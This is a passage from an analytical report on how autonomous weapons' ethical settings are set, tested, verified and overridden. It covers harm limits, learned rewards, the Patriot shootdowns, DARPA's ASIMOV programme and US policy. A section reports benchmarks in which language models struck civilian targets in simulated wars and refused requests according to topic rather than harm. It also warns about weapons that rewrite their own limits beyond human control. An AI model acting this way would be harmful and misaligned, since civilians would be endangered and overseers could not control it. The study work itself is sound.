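Here η is the step size and H is the average harm under the current policy. The multiplier rises while H is above the limit and falls while it is below.

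Suppose the software can use two tactics. The cautious one earns 4 points per mission and causes 0.1 deaths on average. The aggressive one earns 10 points and causes 0.5. The limit is an average of 0.2 deaths per mission, the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 10.

At first the software uses the aggressive tactic because nothing counts against it. Harm exceeds the limit by 0.3, so each update raises the multiplier by 3. After five updates it reaches 15, where the tactics are equally good:

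4 − 15 × 0.1 = 10 − 15 × 0.5 = 2.5

If the software uses the aggressive tactic once more, the multiplier rises to 18. The cautious tactic is then better, and since its harm is 0.1 below the limit, each update lowers the multiplier by 1. After three updates the multiplier is back at 15, and the cycle repeats.

If an engineer multiplies all the mission points by ten, a fixed penalty becomes ten times weaker, even though nobody decided to weaken it. The multiplier would instead rise to about 150, and the software would behave as before. The final multiplier also shows a reviewer how many mission points an expected death counts for under the limit.

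But the software meets the limit only on average. In the example, it uses the aggressive tactic in one mission out of four, so average harm is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Each aggressive mission still has an expected harm of 0.5, two and a half times the limit. Legally, a cautious mission can't make up for a disproportionate attack on another occasion, so a limit used in training can't replace a check on each strike.

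The limit also applies only to the missions in the simulator. If the real streets hold twice as many people, average harm could double to 0.4, and the multiplier would not change because training is over. If the weapon kept training in the field, the multiplier would rise only after people had died. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit weapons that keep learning after activation.

### Learning from judgements and past decisions

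Engineers can avoid writing a reward by hand if they learn one from people. In a common method, people see two possible actions and say which is better. Training gives each action a score, r, so that the difference between two scores fits the share of people who prefer one to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 75% of officers prefer A, its score is about 1.1 higher than B's.

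These scores measure agreement, not moral importance. Suppose 99% of officers say breaking a window is better than killing one civilian, and 99% also say it is better than killing a hundred. In both cases, the learned scores differ by about 4.6. Unless the officers also compare one death with a hundred, the two outcomes get the same score.

The scores also depend on who answers. In the survey described earlier, Israeli and American officers differed over acceptable casualties. A reward learned from both groups would depend on how many comparisons came from each, although no document would list that proportion as a setting.

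Past decisions are less artificial than survey answers because commanders made them with real consequences. But a limited record can fit very different weights. Suppose a commander approved a strike with two expected deaths and refused one with six, and both targets were worth 12 points. Any penalty between 2 and 6 points per death is consistent with both decisions. For a similar target with four expected deaths, a penalty of 2.5 favours the strike and a penalty of 5 rules it out. The learning algorithm has to choose between these penalties without any evidence in the record that favours one over the other.

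Many military records of approved strikes would also have no harm forecast to learn from, because US analysts usually stopped before the stage that estimates casualties. Where a forecast exists, it may be wrong. For example, software trained only on what the approving officer knew before the 2017 Mosul strike would learn that the strike was acceptable. Records from the invasion of Iraq would also reflect a much higher cut-off value than later commanders usually had. An approval shows what somebody allowed under the orders and information of the time, and it may be a poor guide to what the law permits.

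Learned judgements can also depend on superficial features of the examples. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's moral ratings with those of language models, which learn from huge collections of text. The ratings matched well on 30 familiar scenarios. But when the researchers changed a few words and so altered the meaning, the models often kept the same ratings even though people changed theirs. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two as largely equal. A weapon's software could similarly fail to distinguish soldiers who are "regrouping" from soldiers who are "surrendering".

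### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested language models' handling of civilian harm more openly than that of any other learned system. Militaries are considering these models mainly for planning and advice, so the results have little direct bearing on a drone's control software. But they do show how restraint works when a system has learned it rather than had it entered as a setting.

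The models look safest when a request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98%.

GPT-4o did worse when an unlawful attack was one option among many. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets and five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power facilities, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

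| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation had up to 252 actions, and these strikes were a small share of them, but the civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The region of the conflict had little effect.

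Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on three historical strikes, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because each figure was fixed, the rise shows that the models shifted towards deadlier types of target, but not that they accepted more deaths for the same target.

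The average can also mislead. A model that struck one hospital, with a figure of 210, would average 210. If it also struck 20 bridges, its average would fall to about 15, even though the total harm would rise. A reviewer using this kind of test should also ask for the total and the worst strike.

Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no humans played for comparison. The study is decent evidence that these models differed and that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee restraint, but it can't show how often any of them would recommend an unlawful strike in a real headquarters.

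*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer or smaller models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to draft a plan of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to judge whether each plan was lawful.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations that tested compliance, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for a laptop, complied in 31.0%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%.

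Models that mentioned the relevant legal constraints more often also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. This is plausible, but more capable models could be better at both. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance in all five models that could do so, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which gives the explanation some support.

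Refusals were a poor guide to lawfulness here too. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. The refusals seem to reflect sensitivity to the topic more than judgement about harm.

The most relevant result for a weapon is that compressing a model can reduce its compliance. Engineers can fit a model on small hardware by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. When Li and colleagues cut the precision from 16 bits to 4, compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 14.5% for Qwen3.5-4B. Both small models were unfit for this work even before compression, but the drop means that a state can't approve an uncompressed model and assume that the compressed version on a drone will comply as often.

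The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, and on 27 sample cases, even the best judges disagreed with human experts about 7% of the time, which is close to Claude's violation rate of 8%. The gap between 92% and 31% is far too large to be explained by judging errors, but the order of the top few models could be wrong.

Neither simulation shows how many civilian deaths a model would accept for a given military gain. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the expected deaths and the value of the target separately and find the point where the model changes its answer.

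### Choices that no set of weights can describe

Even that experiment would produce a meaningful exchange rate only if the model's choices were consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three military targets of equal value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage allied tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no scores for badness can represent its judgments, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

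The tests had five models judge everyday moral violations, not military cases. Each model compared pairs of violations at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. Only 36 sets matched a single ranking at least half the time for every pair. Only eight did so at least 90% of the time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping which option came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

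Averaging each model's choices over the 12 sets hid almost all of this. In the averages that Wasson and colleagues calculated, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that a model picks the first violation as worse.

| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
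|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Y against Z | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| X against Z | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first set, X is worse than Y, Y is worse than Z, and Z is worse than X. The second set reverses this cycle. But the averages rank X as worst, then Y, then Z, an order that matches neither set. An engineer who turned those averages into weights would encode a moral view that isn't the model's.

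The order and wording of moral questions also affect people's answers, and Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first. Reasoning might have made the models more consistent. Still, a weapon handles one case at a time and can't average its choices over 12 versions of the same strike, so a reviewer should ask for the results of each version. If designers use a language model to compare possible strikes, the software could query it twice, reversing the options the second time, and hold fire whenever the answers conflict.

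## Testing whether the settings are right

Testing a weapon's settings can mean three things. Suppose an officer approves a threshold of 0.95 for identifying radars. Testers can check that the software holds fire below 0.95, since a programmer may have entered 0.59 by mistake. They can also check that the threshold has the intended effect, so that only about one in twenty objects scoring just above it is not a radar. Finally, someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

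| Question | Methods that help answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software apply the setting? | Code inspection, formal verification, tests with known inputs | Whether the inputs will be true in the field |
| Does the setting produce the intended behaviour? | Simulation, field trials, investigation of real strikes | Whether the trials resemble the next war |
| Is the intended behaviour right? | Legal review and moral argument | People may agree on every fact and still disagree |

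### Proving that software follows its rules

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. One form, model checking, searches every sequence of steps the program could take for one that breaks a rule, whereas ordinary testing tries only some sequences.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to the decisions of an uncrewed civilian aircraft that has run out of normal plans. A planner proposes emergency actions and labels each with the harms it risks. The designers have ranked those harms, and the software picks the action whose worst harm is least serious, using the other harms to break ties.

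In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The software turns it left, which risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right would risk damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, and going straight on would risk hitting a crewed aircraft.

The team verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft keeps flying towards the one the software controls. The model checker tried every order in which the emergency plans might succeed or fail. It showed that whenever the software chose a plan that broke a rule, every untried plan would have broken a rule at least as serious. Checking each property took less than half a minute and covered 54 states of the program.

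The same method could catch serious errors in a weapon. For instance, a program written from the early outline of the ethical governor can fire even when no proportionate attack exists, and the method could find the path that leads to this. It could also find the cases where the prototype picks a more damaging attack over a less damaging one, if someone thought to check for them.

However, the proof covers only what the software does with the information it has. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain the difference in logical notation. Ideally, engineers would prove

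□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens. They instead prove

□ B ¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". A belief here is just a statement that the software has stored as true. A 2016 journal article, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, includes this qualification in its main claim, that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

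The brake failure shows why the qualification matters. If the planner has no data about the member of staff, it will rank turning right, which appears to risk only the aircraft, above turning left, which also risks the lights. The aircraft would turn right and might hit the person, even though the proof would still be valid.

Proving less means engineers don't have to model the whole world. The model checker gives the software every possible combination of inputs, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. But 20 true-or-false inputs have about a million combinations (2²⁰), and Dennis and colleagues left open how well their method would scale.

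A proof can also fail to reveal a wrong setting. The published code for the brake failure ranks harms in the opposite order from the text, so hitting a crewed aircraft counts as the least serious. An aircraft controlled by software using those ranks would continue straight ahead. The listing is probably a mistake, since the team reports that the aircraft turned left, but Nallur warns that a small typing error could similarly reverse another robot's priorities.

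A model checker would catch such an error if a reviewer wrote the property from the intended ranking, but not if an engineer copied the ranking from the code. Someone other than the programmer should therefore write the properties. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which describes a current version of the same model checker, suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them.

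Nallur also objects that the method assumes a single context, foreseen by the designers, in which only one plan could apply. The objection about plans is mistaken, since the aircraft chooses among several, but the objection about context is fair. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designers knew every context and that the aircraft flew only in civilian ones. Their ranking also ignores how much harm a plan causes, so a plan that risks one person's life ties with a plan that risks fifty, which makes the ranking inadequate for a weapon that has to limit civilian casualties.

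### How many clean trials are enough

To find out how often a weapon makes mistakes, testers have to run trials. If the chance of a wrongful attack is p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the weapon's failure rate is below about 1%. A weapon with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such test programmes. The 1% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

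Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. The total rises to about 47,000 if one trial fails and about 63,000 if two do. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 would take more than eight years, so testers have to rely heavily on simulation.

A simulator can produce 30,000 trials quickly, but they may not be independent. Suppose engineers make 1,000 versions of each of 30 street scenes by moving the cars and changing the light. If the software's mistakes depend mostly on the street, the 30,000 trials are worth little more than 30, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.01%. A hundred consecutive video frames of one bus are likewise close to a single trial.

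A good overall result can also come from a test with too few trials in some conditions. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in fog, the upper bound for fog is 1%, a hundred times the overall figure. A reviewer should ask how many trials took place in each condition where the commander may use the weapon.

The reviewer also needs to know whether the rate is per vehicle or per mission. If the weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each civilian vehicle it meets, and it meets 1,000 on a mission, about one mission in ten will include a wrongful attack.

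### Why a clean record stops applying

As with calibration, the bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and even cloudy weather can invalidate it. Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and military autonomy in *Trust or Bust* and concluded that nobody can fully assure such weapons' reliability in operations, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and war brings unexpected situations. Fighter jets have the same problem, but a pilot may notice that something is wrong and turn back.

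Test statistics are much less useful when an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. Suppose one vehicle marking in a million makes the software mistake a bus for a military vehicle. If each trial uses a random marking, 30,000 trials have about a 97% chance of missing the problem, but an enemy who discovers the marking can use it every time. Testers should hire people to look for such weaknesses, but if those people find none, testers still can't calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

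Software updates also undo the guarantee, because the trials tested an earlier version. If engineers fix a mistake and rerun the scenario that exposed it, they learn whether the fix works there, but not whether it has caused a mistake elsewhere. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adapting systems may change their own operating parameters beyond what people can monitor or control. If a weapon changes after every mission, no version will have evidence from more than one mission.

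Some test evidence still applies after a setting changes. If the identification threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and everything else stays the same, a single look can't lead the weapon to attack an object that it wouldn't have attacked before. The old upper bound on wrongful attacks per object therefore still holds, though the weapon may search for longer and encounter more objects.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

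During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, 2003, it destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On April 2, it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria. Those criteria covered many missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

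Other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado sent no reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, which the board thought was probably because of a power failure. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that coalition aircraft also used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired in self-defence. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

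Nothing in this account suggests that the software misapplied its criteria. Engineers could have proved that it followed them, and the Tornado would still have met the criteria. Human approval did not correct the bad setting either, because the crew had little information that could contradict what the screen showed.

In the Hornet's case, a US Central Command investigation found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In a 2005 report on the system's wider performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriots with eight successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and a probable ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even an error that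 was very unlikely on any one occasion could lead to a shootdown.

If there were two million such opportunities, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of one in a million. Testers would have needed about three million trials without a failure to show beforehand that the rate was lower than that.

More testing alone would not have been enough. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, but nobody had fixed it. The board also described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

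### When nobody knows the right answer

Investigators could at least establish whose aircraft the Patriots had hit. Many of a weapon's decisions have no such answer to check against.

One proposed test, the "ethical Turing test" described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The score depends on which ethicist is used. If two ethicists agree on 80% of cases, a machine that copies one of them perfectly scores 100% with that one and 80% with the other. Experts' answers about acceptable civilian casualties varied widely, so a high score on that question may show only that the machine's choices match that ethicist's opinion.

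Many researchers test machines on ethical dilemmas, and Nallur found that they often count a system as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. He knew of no substitute for careful and expensive experiments. Dennis and Fisher, who specialise in proving that systems are correct, argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) that collecting values from the people affected doesn't guarantee correctness either. Their model checker can prove that software obeys a ranking of harms, but it can't determine where the ranking should come from.

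Real strikes provide better evidence than dilemmas, but militaries miss much of the harm. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated coalition airstrikes in Iraq and calculated that they killed civilians at more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Missing reports can make a weapon look far safer than it is. Suppose a weapon carries out 300 strikes and nobody reports a civilian death. The earlier formula gives an upper bound of 1% for the share of strikes that kill civilians. If only one such strike in 31 is reported, the upper bound rises to about 31%.

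Evidence about restraint is even harder to get. An attack leaves wreckage that somebody may examine, but when the weapon holds fire and the vehicle drives away, usually nobody learns what the vehicle was. If it was a radar, it may later help to shoot down an aircraft, and the commander will ask why the weapon did not attack it. No report records that the setting worked when the vehicle was a family car.

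Staff hear about too few of the wrongful attacks and too few of the times when restraint saved someone, but they are more likely to hear about the drawbacks of restraint. Both gaps make a setting look stricter than it should be, so staff who adjust the threshold from these records will tend to loosen it.

Testers can reduce the bias by choosing a random sample of the objects a weapon spared and using other aircraft or people on the ground to identify them. They can also run the software on recorded flights without giving it control of a weapon, then have investigators establish what each object was. Both methods can show whether the software identified an object correctly, but not whether the expected harm would have been excessive.

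### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The most ambitious attempt to measure such decisions is the *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It invited teams to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme focuses on autonomous weapons because DARPA considers them the hardest case, but it doesn't build any.

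In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Saab says its team includes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes its partnership with New South Wales. The New Republic reports that DARPA's budget request allotted $5 million to the programme, followed by $22 million in 2025. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

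DARPA planned to judge the benchmarks on three measures over 24 months. Coverage is the share of scenarios and systems that a benchmark can evaluate. Repeatability is based on how much small changes in a scenario alter the score. Compactness is based on how few dimensions a benchmark can use while keeping at least 90% of its coverage. These measures are sensible, but a benchmark that gave every scenario the same score could do well on all three. DARPA also wanted an advisory group on ethics and law to review the results from a human point of view, and that group would be mostly responsible for noticing wrong scores.

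DARPA doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the benchmarks by late 2026. Its programme summary, *ASIMOV*, listed no results in January. The closest thing to a public result is a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues describe in *REBAR* (2026). It almost certainly comes from the programme, although the connection is indirect. Several of its developers work at Kitware, which says it won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). Others work at Duality, which makes the simulator and has announced that it joined the programme (Military Embedded Systems, *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program*, 2025).

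REBAR breaks five Pentagon principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a certain vehicle. Each gets a difficulty rating from 0 to 100. The software generates thousands of variations of a mission and combines the results into a readiness score and a "confidence" figure, which is the share of tasks the system passed.

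In an example from Diller and colleagues, a system attempts three tasks twice. Each run's score is the difficulty of the easiest task the system passed in that run.

| | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Task B | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Task C | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Score for the run | | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | | 100% | 67% |

The final score is the average, 40, with a confidence of 83%. A system that passed every task in both runs would score only 30, with a confidence of 100%, so failing the easiest task raises the score. Diller and colleagues report both figures so that users can see successes and failures separately, but a buyer who compared only the scores would choose the worse system. Reporting the pass rate at each level of difficulty would be clearer.

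The meaning of "ethical difficulty" is a deeper problem. In the vehicle-detection example, difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, which affect how well the drone can see. But DARPA wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, and explicitly excluded how well they detect objects. Even at noon under a clear sky, a radar beside a school presents a much harder choice than a radar in a desert.

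REBAR can vary other conditions, including the number of bystanders, and it can give the software perfect information about nearby objects to test its reasoning separately. But someone would still have to decide how many points of difficulty a school adds, with no measurement to check the number against. The demonstration does not test the hardest decisions, because its drone searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them without attacking.

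Drinkall, who built the simulated conflicts for language models, considers benchmarks necessary but says they can't resolve debates about moral responsibility, lawful military action or human dignity. A more modest use of REBAR would be to compare two versions of the same weapon. If an update makes the drone miss vehicles it used to find, the benchmark could show this even if nobody accepts its scale of ethical difficulty.

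### Legal reviews of weapons whose settings change

Test results also inform legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States instead reviews weapons under its own policy, which also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons separately.

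A review assesses the weapon in its normal or expected use, so it doesn't replace the commander's judgement about a particular attack. The Protocol prescribes no method for reviews and doesn't require states to publish the results, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how thorough a review was.

A reviewer can examine a rifle's design once and expect later copies to work the same way. But a weapon with adjustable settings is in effect a different weapon under each combination of settings. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, which is too many to test.

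One solution is to approve a range for each setting and test the most permissive combination. Suppose commanders may set the identification threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, the limit on expected civilian deaths between 0 and 3, and the duration between 10 and 60 minutes. The reviewer would test a threshold of 0.90, a limit of 3 and a duration of 60 minutes together. If that combination is lawful in the intended area, stricter ones probably are too.

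This works only if one direction is clearly more permissive, which may not be true of weights. A heavier weight on speed could cause more harm beside a bus stop that passengers are about to leave, but less beside a stadium where a crowd is about to arrive. Reviewers would have to test several values in different situations and rely on the prohibitions and harm limits to rule out the worst attacks.

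They also need to decide in advance which changes require a new review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews says states must also review an existing weapon when they modify it in a way that alters its function. Software engineers make many smaller changes, and each affects different evidence.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Move the weapon to a new region | Proofs that the code obeys its rules | Identification errors, calibration and harm forecasts under local conditions |
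| Replace or compress the image-recognition model | Proofs about how the rules use the model's output | All identification results |
| Add a protected site to the map | Results elsewhere | A check that the weapon recognises the new entry and holds fire |
| Change the weights | Tests of prohibitions and limits, if separate code enforces them | Choices among the permitted attacks |
| Lower the identification threshold | Proofs that the code applies whatever threshold it has | The rate of wrongful attacks at the new value |

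A reviewer should ask for proof that the version on the weapon is the one the testers examined. The reviewer should also see the failures as well as the successes, and find out whether engineers used the test scenes to tune the software. If they did, a clean result on those scenes is weak evidence that the software will handle new ones.

A weapon that changes its own settings in the field is the hardest to review, because the values it will use in an attack may not exist when the review takes place. A state could let the software adjust the settings only within limits enforced by separate, unchanging code, and then review the weapon as though it would always use the most permissive values within those limits. If the software can rewrite the limits, or if nobody can say which values are the most permissive, the reviewer can't determine whether the weapon's expected use would be lawful and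 should refuse to approve it.

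## Approving, changing and overriding the settings

A legal review can approve a range for each setting, but someone still has to choose the values for a mission, and someone else may want to change them afterwards. The approval protects civilians only if the people who can change the settings stay within the approved ranges and investigators can later check whether they did.

### Georgia Tech's responsibility advisor

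In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a "responsibility advisor", designed to accompany their ethical governor, that makes people accept specific responsibilities before a mission and whenever they override the governor. Robert Sparrow had argued that somebody must be responsible for any war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous machine did. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan responded by having people knowingly accept responsibility in advance.

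The partly built prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks whether they may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already authorised.
3. The software explains each obligation to use force in plain language and shows related cases from the news. The operator accepts the obligations one at a time.
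4. The software shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept final responsibility, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

The design also makes whoever writes the rules of engagement responsible for them, and whoever turns them into code responsible for the translation. An investigator could then tell whether a bad strike came from a bad order or from code that didn't match it. If the coded laws of war change after the operator's training, the operator must be told and must acknowledge in writing that they understand the consequences.

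This records who accepted the obligations and makes it hard for them to claim that nobody told them the rules, but it doesn't ensure that they read them. An operator who has accepted the same obligations on forty missions may stop reading them, and one whose commander has already authorised the mission may not feel free to refuse. The five steps also don't include separate approval of numerical values, so an operator could accept "engage enemy convoys" without asking why the identification threshold is 0.95.

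Arkin and colleagues reported only one test, a feasibility check in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The team was still running experiments on the more important question of whether the advice made users follow the law more closely.

Sparrow's objection also partly holds. It is fair to blame the person who signed off on the settings if that person was able to understand and refuse them. Otherwise, the signature mostly protects the people who wrote the settings from blame.

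### Overrides

In this design, a single operator can immediately stop the weapon from firing, without giving a reason. Overriding the governor when it has blocked an attack requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The software lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator has to check off each one. The software then notifies higher authorities, and the team also wanted it to send a record to military lawyers and international authorities.

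Stopping an attack should be easier than forcing one, so this is a sensible arrangement. But the logic that the team published for it has a dangerous flaw. It uses a single override switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Weapon can't fire |
| Hold fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
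| Fire | On | Weapon can't fire |

Suppose the governor permits an attack on a radar truck, but the operator notices a school bus and turns the switch on, which stops the weapon from firing. A few seconds later the governor also detects the bus and withdraws its permission. Because the switch is still on, the weapon can now fire. The operator was trying to stop the attack but has instead permitted one that breaks a rule, without the second person's authorisation.

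A finished system might clear the switch in time, but a programmer who implemented the table literally would build in the fault. The system should instead have two controls. The stop control should always take precedence, and any release control should require two people and apply to only one rule and one attack.

Requiring two people to enter codes also provides less protection if one commands the other, because a superior who wants the strike can order the operator to enter the second code. A second person from outside the chain of command, such as a legal adviser, would be a better check, though slower.

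Whether the system should allow a forced attack depends on which rule the attack would break. Overriding a commander's order not to fire near a border may be lawful if someone with the authority to change the order approves, but overriding the ban on attacking civilians is not lawful. The team drew on Michael Walzer's view that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt, but the law makes no such exception. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to force an attack entirely, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing", and this is the right choice for rules that encode the laws of war.

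### Directive 3000.09 and its status in late 2026

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the required judgement concerns how, when, where and why people use the weapon. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each strike. A commander who chooses an area, a time limit and a confidence threshold may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks every target. This makes the quality of those choices very important, but the word "appropriate" gives a reviewer no way to tell a good threshold from a bad one.

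The directive requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before anyone fields it, unless it belongs to an exempt category, such as certain defensive systems that people supervise. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

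After a change to the software, testers must check that its safety features still work. The system needs a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Lowering a threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 does not obviously change any of these, although it means that a wrongful attack is weighted as equal to 19 missed targets instead of 99. A state that wants to control such changes must specify in the original approval which values commanders may use.

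NDTV reported in June 2026 that a new presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline was around September, but no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. It is safest to assume that the 2023 directive still applies, but anyone relying on it should check.

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, it envisions AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

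The organisations involved are changing too. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that a small office will prepare the command by October 2027 while coordinating investment and designing a faster buying process. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders were still setting up the command on November 30, when they issued a memo with near-term deadlines.

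A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. This might speed up testing, but the people who want the weapon in service would also decide whether it had passed. An outside body would need the power to see the results and object.

### The British debate over human involvement

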